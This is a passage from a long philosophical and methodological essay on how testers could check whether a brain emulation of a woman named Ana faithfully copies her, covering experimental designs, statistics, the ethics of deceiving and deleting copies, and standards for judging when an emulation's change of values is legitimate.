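The rebuilt setting must leave the emulation more than one sensible choice, because otherwise even a poor brain model could look right. Carboncopies Foundation raises this problem with the virtual fly, whose surroundings may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each step. The money test is safer, because a sensible person could choose either sum.

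The emulation's memory is a harder problem. The emulation would remember agreeing to a scan that could happen only after Ana's death. If it woke up in good health in a familiar room, it would probably guess that it was an emulation.

Suppose the copy is perfect, and knowing for certain that it is an emulation would lower its rate from 30% to 15%. If the rate falls in proportion to its confidence that it is an emulation, 90% confidence would give a rate of 16.5%. Testers who thought they had recreated the old situation would wrongly attribute the drop to a copying error. They should ask the emulation what it believed, but only after it has made its choices, because the question would reveal its situation.

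Ideally, the testers would put the original under the same suspicion and compare the two, but no living Ana would remember going in for the scan.

Rehearsals might make the comparison between the original person and the emulation fairer. A person could go under anaesthetic several times, knowing that one of those times would be the real scan but not which. Each time they woke in the test room, they would wonder whether the scan had already happened, and so would their emulation. The testers could then compare two people with much the same doubt, without lying to either. This would work only if the simulated room and body felt exactly like the real ones. The law would also have to let technicians preserve the brain of someone who had been answering questions the day before.

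### Two results for Ana's discount rate

Suppose the testers get past these problems and compare an unaware emulation in the old setting with an informed one in the new setting. The total change since the baseline has two parts:

E(new) − O(old) = [E(old) − O(old)] + [E(new) − E(old)]

The earlier equation divided the same total but relied on O(new), whereas testers can measure every score in this one. The table shows two possible results, both with a baseline of 30%.

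| Unaware, old setting | Informed, new setting | E(old) − O(old) | E(new) − E(old) | Likely cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 15% | −14 points | −1 point | The copy |
| 29% | 15% | −1 point | −14 points | The new situation |

If each average comes from ten sessions, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 1.3 points. With only one session each, it would be about 4.2 points. With ten sessions, a difference of 1 point could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 14 points could not.

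If the unaware emulation gives 16%, nearly the whole fall happened without anyone telling it that it was an emulation, so the testers should suspect a copying error. But they should first check that it hadn't guessed what it was, and that they had recreated everything in Ana's old situation that could affect her choice. For example, if Ana took her baseline tests in the week her rent was due, an emulation with no rent to pay is not in the same situation.

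If the unaware emulation's rate is 29%, it chose almost exactly as Ana did until its situation changed, and the new situation caused the fall in the emulation's rate. But Ana might have responded differently to the same change. If her own rate would have fallen only to 25%, the copying error would be 1 point in the old setting and 10 points in the new one.

A fault that made the emulation too trusting could have little effect in the old room, where nobody promised it anything unusual. The effect could appear in its new life, where the company promises that the emulation will run for centuries and that every payment will arrive on time. The emulation would believe all of this, while Ana would have believed about a third of it.

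An AI system can also reproduce many of a person's old answers without copying anything from their brain. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a preprint about AI "personality clones" rather than brain emulations, cites a study by Park and colleagues of 1,052 Americans. The team interviewed each person for two hours and built an AI agent from the interview. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

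Testers could learn more by measuring how Ana's choices change when her circumstances do. Before the scan, they could give her the money test after she has fasted, after she has received an unexpected gift and after she has been given a reason to doubt that they would pay, then later repeat all three with the emulation. If doubt raised Ana's rate by 10 points but the emulation's by only 2, they would have found the excessive trust.

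Zanichelli and colleagues ask for something similar at the level of neurons, with checks that include an emulation's responses to controlled disturbances. Brunet sets the same standard for personality clones, saying the best one "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". But testers can put a living person through only small changes. Even if Ana responds to a fast and a gift just as her emulation does, testers would still have to assume that the match holds for a change as large as becoming an emulation.

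### Restoring the old life one piece at a time

The testers could also start with the informed emulation in its new life and restore one old condition at a time. They might restore Ana's hunger, then her life expectancy, then a world without copies of her. If the rate rose from 15% to 28% when hunger returned, they would know that the emulation's patience depended on not being hungry.

This is much like switching off a brain stimulator, and it has the same weaknesses. A faulty copy that overreacts to a full stomach would also go back to the old rate, and an accurate copy might not if it had learned something in the meantime.

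Some conditions are easier to restore than others. Hunger affects the brain whatever the emulation believes, so the testers only need to change the signals from its body. But life expectancy affects choices through belief, so if the operator secretly deleted the backup, the emulation would be in more danger but would have no reason to choose differently.

Brunet proposes an experiment to separate the effect of believing in resets from the effect of the resets themselves. Some AI agents would believe that their operator could reset them, and others would not. Within each group, the operator would actually reset only some of them. Brunet predicts that an agent's caution and commitment will depend on what it believes rather than on what the operator secretly does. Ana's testers could secretly change the backups to check their own work. If the emulation's rate still shifted, the emulation had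 probably found out about the change.

To restore Ana's mortality, the company would have to expose the emulation to a real risk of being deleted. At the 0.28% yearly risk of death for a 45-year-old, it would delete about three of every thousand emulations in the first year. Otherwise, it could lie to the emulation or ask it to imagine a shorter future. Restoring a world without copies would be just as awkward, because even if the company paused all the other copies, the emulation would know that the company could restart them.

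Restoring one condition at a time can also miss causes that work together. Suppose Ana wanted money early because her rent was due and she had no savings to pay it with. Her emulation pays no rent and has plenty of savings. The testers bring back the rent and the savings problem separately, then together:

| | Emulation's savings | Ana's old savings |
|---|---|---|
| No rent | 15% | 16% |
| Ana's old rent | 16% | 29% |

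An emulation with savings can pay the rent easily, and one that pays no rent doesn't need the savings. Someone who tested only one condition at a time would conclude that neither mattered and would mistake a change caused entirely by the emulation's circumstances for a copying error. Brunet recommends testing combinations for this reason, but four conditions have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024.

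### Giving different copies different news

Medical researchers randomly assign patients to treatments so that the groups will be alike on average, but emulations could start out exactly alike. The company could start 50 copies from the same stored state, tell 25 chosen at random that they will run for centuries, and tell the other 25 that the operator may close within a year. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would then come from what they were told.

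If the emulation software has no randomness, copies that start from the same state and receive the same inputs will do exactly the same thing, so together they count as one observation. A company could announce that all 25 copies had become more patient when it had only repeated the same test 25 times.

To get separate observations, the testers would need something like the variation between Ana's own sessions. They could test copies on different simulated days, change the order of the questions or add random variation to the neurons' firing. If the results are then independent and vary by 3 points, as Ana's did, more copies give a more precise estimate:

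| Copies in each group | Standard error of the difference between groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points |
| 25 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points |

Extra copies can't average out an error that they all share. If the tracing software made a mistake that lowers every copy's rate by 5 points, the average of a million copies will be 5 points too low. The experiment would show precisely how this emulation responds to news, including any faults in its response.

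Two teams could build emulations from the same images with different software. Their tracing errors and guesses would differ, which would expose some of the shared mistakes, but damage from preserving the brain would affect both. Emulating other people would also help, and Brunet asks for several people and several clones of each. If copies of forty different people all became more patient on hearing that they would run for centuries, a bad scan of Ana would be a poor explanation for her result, though a fault in the method used to make all forty could still explain it.

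The testers would also have to keep the copies apart. If copies given good news talked to copies given bad news, both groups would learn that the testers had told them different things, and neither would trust what it had heard.

### Asking Ana in advance

All the experiments so far test the emulation. Before the scan, the testers could ask Ana herself how she would choose if she were an emulation with a given body, income and life expectancy. Her answer would be direct evidence about O(new). To make her take the question seriously, the company could set money aside and pay the emulation according to what she decides.

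Suppose she says 18%. If she is right, the new situation accounts for 12 points of the fall to 15%, and copying for only 3. Two kinds of research bear on whether she is likely to be right, and they support different answers.

Economists often ask people to make decisions for situations that may never arise. Under the strategy method, the second player in a game says in advance how they would respond to each move the first player could make. Under the direct-response method, they see the move before deciding. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, found 29 comparisons of the two. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine were mixed. In one, 63 people made decisions about insuring various sums of money they might receive. They could change their decisions once they knew the real sum, and only two did.

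Answers given in advance were less reliable about punishment. In one game, 42% of players paid a small amount to punish somebody who had just treated them selfishly, but none of those who answered in advance said they would. In all five studies of punishment or rejected offers that Brandts and Charness found, people punished or rejected more often when they responded to a real move. People may find it hard to be angry about something that hasn't happened.

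*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) is more reassuring. This newer and much larger experiment compared the methods online with over 8,000 participants. Answering in advance did not appear to change how readily people rejected unfair offers or rewarded cooperation. It did make them less likely to reject fair offers or reward a player who had not cooperated, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes.

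Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, warn that advance answers can mislead when a decision about one case affects how someone feels about another. For example, Ana might give similar answers for her human and emulated selves because she doesn't want to seem greedier as an emulation.

These experiments suggest that Ana could plan her money choices quite well for a situation she understood. But the players knew what it was like to win or lose a few dollars, and she doesn't know what it is like to be an emulation. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are good at predicting whether they will like something and much worse at predicting how strongly they will feel or for how long. College students expected their happiness to depend heavily on whether they got a good or a bad dormitory, but a year later those in good dormitories and those in bad ones were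 almost equally happy.

Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons for such mistakes. People focus on the event and forget everything else that will fill their days. They also don't foresee how quickly they will come to terms with bad news, partly because they do it without noticing. People who are calm or well fed make a different mistake when they try to imagine strong cravings. For example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week.

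One of their examples resembles Ana's bet. Most people refused an even chance of winning $5 or losing $3. They expected a loss to affect them more than a win, but when they played, it didn't. Ana may have refused her bet because of the same mistake. If her emulation lost a few bets and found that it didn't much mind, it might start accepting them. It would have learned something about its feelings, but its values could still be the same as hers.

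Psychologists dispute how large these errors are. Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer argued in 2012 that people may overestimate how long a feeling will last but are better at predicting its initial strength than earlier research suggested. *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) replied that the 2012 paper left out many contrary studies and miscoded some of those it included. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, call the evidence mixed and suspect that differences in how researchers measure feelings may explain part of the disagreement.

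Ana's prediction that her rate would fall therefore deserves more trust than the figure of 18%. The testers could improve the figure by asking her to describe an ordinary week as an emulation before she answers. A similar exercise made football fans' predictions about a win or a loss less extreme. The testers could also let her practise controlling a virtual body for some weeks. Reinhard Selten, who introduced the strategy method in 1967, similarly had people play a game before they planned their moves in it.

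The testers could also check how well she knows herself by asking her to predict her discount rate after a fast or an unexpected gift, then measuring it. If her predictions were wrong by 6 percentage points on average, the testers should allow at least that much error around her 18%.

The emulation will also remember making Ana's prediction. If it wants to prove it is Ana, it could repeat her answer, so a faulty emulation with a good memory would pass. Asking Ana about many different sums and delays would make her answers harder to recall. Asking the emulation afterwards what Ana would have chosen could not replace her prediction, because it would rely on copied memories, as the then-test does.

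### Tracing the choice inside the emulation

In the most direct experiment, testers would find the neural activity that carries the belief "I am an emulation", suppress it and repeat the money test from the same stored state. If nothing else differs between the two runs, any change in the answer must come from the suppression. A rise from 15% to 29% would mean that the emulation's patience depends on knowing what it is. If the rate stayed at 15%, its patience would more likely come from its body, its speed or a fault.

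Nobody can yet suppress a single belief like this. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers can't in general decode what neurons' firing means. The belief may also involve much of the brain and be linked to many other beliefs. If the testers suppressed only that belief, the emulation might still know that strangers live in its flat and that its sister has been to its funeral, but not know why, and the confusion could change its answer. As a check, the testers could suppress an unrelated belief with as many connections, such as the belief that a neighbour has moved abroad, and see whether the discount rate stays the same.

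Even a clear result would explain only how the emulation reached its decision. Carboncopies Foundation argues that checking an emulation means comparing its internal activity with that of the biological brain. Ana never held this belief, so there would be nothing to compare. The pathway from the belief to the choice might itself be faulty, and the experiment would trace it correctly without revealing the fault.

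### What testers may do to an emulation

Many of these experiments would be unacceptable with a human participant. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes an example from the paper, in which pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruel impulse as pinching a real mouse's. The analogy is even easier to draw for Ana's emulation, because it could describe what the testers were doing to it and ask them to stop.

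In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that runs an emulation called Emma. The company stages situations to find out what she really wants and sometimes lets her think she has escaped into the real world. It erases her memory between tests and runs copies of her in sealed virtual worlds. These methods are close to those Ana's testers would use, although Emma is a blend of thousands of people and the company wants to make her safe rather than check that she matches anyone. Bradley and Saad argue that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong, and that the company's treatment of Emma plausibly wrongs her too.

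Hiding the news requires deception, which Brandts and Charness note is forbidden in experimental economics even when the stakes are a few dollars. Ana could agree to it before the scan. But her emulation would remember agreeing, so the more precisely she knew what she was consenting to, the less likely the deception would work. Brunet wants people to consent to how researchers will use their biographical data and for how long, and to be able to withdraw that consent. An emulation couldn't withdraw consent to a test it didn't know about. The rehearsals under anaesthetic are better in this respect, because Ana and her emulation would both know that they were in doubt and why.

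After an experiment with many copies, the company could keep the copies running, pause them or delete them. Deleting a copy after a one-hour test would destroy an hour of experience, which some people might compare to a drug that wipes out an hour's memory. After a year, the copy would have friends and plans of its own, and deleting it would be much more like killing someone. Short tests from a stored state are therefore easier to defend than long ones. Testers would also have to justify the number of copies they make, because going from 25 copies in each group to 100 would reduce the standard error by less than half a point and create 150 more people, if emulations are people.

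The company should settle some ethical questions before it runs anything. Brunet wants researchers to state their position on the moral status of short-lived agents before creating any. Linssen and Koene foresee that an emulation in distress might ask its operator to end it and destroy the backups, and that operators might disagree about whether to comply. They also warn that access to a whole brain's activity would make it comparatively easy to read someone's memories and thoughts. Testers who could find one belief about being an emulation could probably find many others, including some that Ana had never told her sister.

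## When is a real change of values legitimate?

Suppose the experiments show that Ana's emulation is an accurate copy. In its first week it chose as she would have. Ten years later it wants different things, and no change in its money, body or prospects explains why. Its values have changed through experience, as hers might have if she had lived. Her sister could accept all this and still think something had gone wrong.

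She might dislike the new values, but people can only judge values by using other values, and their verdict would depend on whether they used Ana's old ones or the emulation's new ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper by Nora Ammann, argues that whether a change of values is legitimate depends on how it came about. On this view, a legitimate change can still end in bad values.

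Other people would judge a change of values by whether the person approved of it, before or after it happened, or by how much of the person is left. These standards often agree in ordinary life, but they could easily conflict for an emulation.

### Approval in advance

Before the scan, Ana could write down which changes she would accept. She might be happy to become more patient but not to stop caring about her sister. If her emulation did stop caring, she might want the company to delete it and restart it from its first-day backup. This standard is attractive because it lets the person whose values are at stake decide before anyone has altered them.

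Some people leave similar instructions about dementia in an advance directive, which tells doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer decide. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. As Byers (2020) explains in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, Dworkin thinks doctors should follow the directive even though Margo enjoys her life and shows no wish to die.

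Dworkin separates people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical" interests, which concern whether what they care about comes true. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, a sailor loves his wooden boat, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives by their own values, including the part they will spend with dementia.

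In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) added that people can't be sure how they will fare with dementia, and that patients often adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with moderate Alzheimer's disease can no longer form critical interests. A patient may have stopped caring about her independence but still care about her family, even if she is too confused to act on this without help. Jaworska argues that a patient's ability to value things is enough to give her present interests authority over her earlier ones.

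All three are arguing about patients who have lost abilities. An accurate emulation would be as capable as Ana of running its own life, so even Dworkin would not let her instructions bind it. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If an accident has left the man deranged when he begs, Dworkin thinks doctors should refuse, because he lacks the capacity to cancel his earlier decision. If he is in his right mind, as an accurate emulation of Ana would be, they should give him the blood, because he has changed his decision.

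If the company answers that the emulation isn't Ana, so Ana never changed her mind, that would weaken her claim, because Dworkin's argument assumes that the signer and the patient are the same person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think that if the signer and the patient are two people, letting the signer run the patient's affairs would violate the patient's rights. So Ana's instructions can't bind a competent emulation that rejects them, whether or not it is Ana.

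Her instructions could still matter if a fault left the emulation contradicting itself from day to day. Dworkin suggests that a patient may also have lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices differ radically from his former values. That rule would be dangerous for emulations, because the company could treat any large change of mind as incompetence.

Ana's approval might make a change legitimate even if her disapproval wouldn't rule one out. Suppose she signed a contract allowing "adjustments that help the emulation settle in", and was thinking of treatment for nightmares. The company could use that clause to justify almost anything. The obvious remedy is to require more specific approval, as Dworkin does. He requires that the patient actually made a decision with their present circumstances in mind, and he doesn't accept relatives' views about what would have been in character as a substitute.

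The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that Ana could be specific enough. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that people can't rationally evaluate some experiences by imagining them beforehand. People don't know what being a parent is like until they become one, and becoming one changes what they care about. Paul compares such choices to deciding whether to become a vampire. Becoming an emulation would be at least as hard to imagine.

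Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, answers that Ana can treat uncertainty about her future values like any other uncertainty. Suppose she is deciding whether her emulation should spend a year in a silent community. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the emulation would come to love the silence, making the year worth 20 to it, and a 40% chance that it would hate the silence, making the year worth −5. The expected value is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10. If an ordinary year is worth 8, the silent year is the better choice, even though Ana can't imagine what it would be like.

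Those figures use the emulation's later values. By Ana's present values, the silent year might be worth only 2, while an ordinary year is still worth 8. Pettigrew proposes averaging the values of a person's different selves, with a weight for each. Ana should then approve only if her later self gets more than three-quarters of the weight, but the calculation doesn't determine whether it should. Counting later values also allows abuse, because the company can make any plan look good by altering the emulation until it loves the result.

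### Approval afterwards

The best reason to ask the emulation is that it knows what its life is like, whereas Ana could only guess. Byers describes the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins's argument that something can be good for a person only if it improves their present experience or they value it at the time. If Hawkins is right, the company couldn't claim to be restoring Ana's old values for the emulation's own good if the emulation would hate the result and see no point in it.

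But a company can make an emulation approve of its new values. In Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, the company repeatedly makes its emulation Emma feel stress or fear when she has thoughts it doesn't want, until she stops having them. It adjusts her learning history until she holds her new values deeply and they feel authentic to her. It also gives her an aversion to reflecting on them. Emma would probably say that she was happy with who she had become. Bradley and Saad point out that she could not have consented to this process beforehand, because the process itself produced her consent.

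Approval can also be misleading when nobody has planned it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Unlike the preferences of someone who deliberately learns to want less, they adjust unnoticed to what the person can get. An emulation that could not leave the company's servers might say that it had never cared much for travel.

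The testers could offer that emulation a robot body and a ticket. If it left at once, its contentment had probably been a way of coping with confinement. If it stayed at home, they would learn less, because it might really not care for travel, or confinement might have changed it permanently.

A copying error could also lead the emulation to approve of its new values. If the error had destroyed its attachment to Ana's sister, the emulation would not miss her and would see no reason to complain. In all these cases the emulation judges its new values by those same values, so it would be surprising if it disapproved.

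Someone who thinks later approval makes a change of values legitimate can require more than the emulation saying it is content. *Advance Directives*, a paper on Margo's case, draws on the philosopher John Christman's account of authenticity, in which a value is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to hold it. On this account, the emulation would have to see the full record of what the company did and still approve. This test would detect many manipulations, but not Emma's, because the company has made her avoid that kind of reflection.

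Emulations would allow one further check. The testers could start a second copy from the first-day backup, show it the record and let it talk to the changed emulation. If the second copy came to approve of the new values for reasons it could explain, its approval would count for more than the changed emulation's own, because it started with Ana's values. This wouldn't be conclusive, because the changed emulation might just be persuasive. The check would also mean creating another person for the sake of a test.

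### How the change came about

Ammann explains the process standard by describing people who come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully until he enjoys them. A woman joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The man directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. The cult took most of that control away from the woman. Both end up with the same taste, so the objection to her change must be to how it happened.

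A recommendation system shows a third person so many jazz videos that they become obsessed with jazz. Ammann treats this as a mixed case. Nobody coerced the viewer, but they didn't set out to change, and the system chose the videos largely to make money for its owner.

The man at the concerts raises a puzzle about whether anyone can choose new values for good reasons. If he doesn't yet value jazz, nothing he values seems to give him a reason to work at loving it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration and thinks it can be rational. The aspiring jazz lover already has a faint sense that something in the music is good, and he acts on that sense to grasp the good better. On this view, a large change need not be the blind leap that Paul describes. Ana's emulation could take up a new way of life gradually and check at each stage whether it was finding what it had hoped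 for.

Self-direction is still an imperfect test. People pick up many of their values from parents, schools and friends without deciding to, and few would call all those values illegitimate. Ammann accepts that parenting and education are hard cases for the account. Grief is also a hard case, as with Strohmaier and Messerli's outgoing person who lost all desire for company after learning of a death. That person did not choose the change and could not easily have stopped it, but nothing about how it happened was improper.

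The test can also rule out changes that seem legitimate. Someone with depression might choose a drug that changes what they care about by acting directly on the brain rather than through reasoning, and most people would think that acceptable. The change would be less clearly acceptable if the drug affected their character in a way they hadn't expected, even though they chose to take it. People also sometimes have good reason to begin a change that they can't stop halfway.

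These cases are easier to sort by asking who controlled the change and what the person knew. Nobody used the death to change the grieving person, and the patient chose the drug for their own benefit. The woman in the cult was controlled by people who wanted to change her for their own purposes. This distinction doesn't settle every case, since parents also shape their children's values on purpose. But parents usually leave their children able to question what they were taught, and the company took that ability away from Emma.

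Ammann also warns against preventing legitimate changes. A company that prides itself on accurate copies might reset Ana's emulation to her baseline every month. The resets would keep the emulation matched to her, but they would also stop it from learning from its life the way she had learned from hers.

### How much of the person remains

Ana's sister might not care how a change happened as long as she could still recognise Ana. Parfit's view that survival depends on psychological connections partly supports this standard, but it leaves open which connections matter most to the people around her.

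Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied this by surveying 248 relatives, mostly spouses, of people with a degenerative brain disease. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement, while Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Frontotemporal dementia can make people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. The table gives the average answers.

| Disease | "Still the same person underneath" (1 to 5) | "Seems like a stranger" (1 to 4) | Harm to daily functioning (1 to 5) |
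|---|---|---|---|
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 4.22 | 1.41 | 4.05 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 3.37 | 2.02 | 3.81 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 2.99 | 2.30 | 3.92 |

The three diseases did similar harm to daily life, so severity doesn't explain why relatives found patients with frontotemporal dementia the least recognisable. Strohminger and Nichols estimated the separate effect of each kind of change. When moral traits such as honesty, loyalty and compassion changed by one standard deviation, perceived identity changed by 0.73 of a standard deviation. The figure for difficulty with language was 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in traits such as humour or creativity had no measurable effect.

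The result for memory is less certain than it sounds. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was about half the estimate for moral change, and the sample of 114 was too small to distinguish the memory estimate from zero. The same relatives rated both the patient's character and whether the patient was still the same person, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband might have judged his honesty more harshly for that reason.

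If the main finding holds for emulations, Ana's sister would probably accept a new discount rate or a taste for gambling much more easily than a loss of loyalty. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* quotes Strohminger's conclusion that people can change a good deal and still seem basically the same.

But these diseases make people worse, and relatives may not react the same way to improvement. In experiments by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, people tended to see a change as revealing someone's true self when they thought it was for the better. Suppose Ana's emulation gave a stranger six coins where she had given three. Her friends might say that she had always been generous at heart. If it gave nothing, they might say that the machine had ruined her, although both choices differ from hers by three coins.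 The company could ask people who approve of the new values and people who disapprove of them to judge how much had changed. This would help to separate their recognition of Ana from their approval of the change.

Slow change causes a different problem. If 90% of what matters about Ana survives each year, the emulation will always closely resemble what it was a year earlier, but about 35% of the original will remain after ten years and 12% after twenty. Comparing the emulation with Ana herself would reveal this, but no particular percentage marks the point at which growth becomes loss, and few people of 80 would pass a strict comparison with themselves at 20.

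Continuity can also be perfect when something is plainly wrong, as it would be for the emulation that the company reset every month. Recognising Ana in the emulation therefore gives her sister a reason to stay close to it, but doesn't show that the company has treated it properly.

### Two changed emulations

Suppose one accurate copy of Ana spends ten years helping restore a forest. It joins the project because a friend is working there, reads about the people who may live nearby in two hundred years and gradually comes to care about them. It now gives a third of its income to projects it doesn't expect to see finished. A longer life expectancy can't explain this, because the money will benefit other people. Ana never considered such a change, and at 45 she would have called the donations a waste of money.

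The company that runs a second accurate copy wants it to do more work. The company relies on the clause about helping the emulation settle in, and spends a month weakening the emulation's discomfort at being taken advantage of. The emulation now accepts unpaid overtime and says it has never been so relaxed. It still remembers its childhood, tells the truth and calls its sister every Sunday.

| Standard | Cares more about the distant future | More compliant |
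|---|---|---|
| Ana approved in advance | No | Yes, by the wording of the contract |
| The emulation approves now | Yes | Yes |
| The change came about in an acceptable way | Yes | No |
| Enough of Ana remains | Probably | Probably |

Each emulation meets three of the four standards, so counting standards would not distinguish a person who has grown from one whom a company has altered for profit. Ana's advance approval would favour the wrong emulation. On a stricter reading of the contract, she approved neither change in advance, so this standard still could not distinguish them.

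The family might even prefer the compliant emulation. Strohminger and Nichols' list of moral traits includes obedience, humility and duty, so relatives who noticed more of all three in the emulation might think Ana had become a better person.

Only the process standard distinguishes the two cases correctly. Bradley and Saad indirectly support it by arguing that consent needs stronger evidence when a treatment would ordinarily be harmful and is not mainly for the person's benefit. Doctors already require stronger evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from someone who agrees to a routine procedure. A vague contract clause is far too little evidence of consent to an edit whose purpose is unpaid work.

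The second change is illegitimate for reasons other than the direct edit to the brain model. If that emulation had hated its quick temper, asked for a small adjustment, understood the likely effects and kept the right to undo them, the edit would have been much like taking a medicine. The first change would look worse if the company sold storage contracts lasting centuries and had filled the emulation's days with films about the distant future. To judge either case, an outsider would need a record of every edit and of how the operator chose what the emulation saw.

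Showing that a change was illegitimate doesn't settle what to do about it. The compliant emulation is competent and likes its life, so restoring its old values by force would be another imposed change. It is better to tell it what happened and let it decide. But it would probably agree to the restoration if the testers suggested it, or to staying as it is if the company asked.
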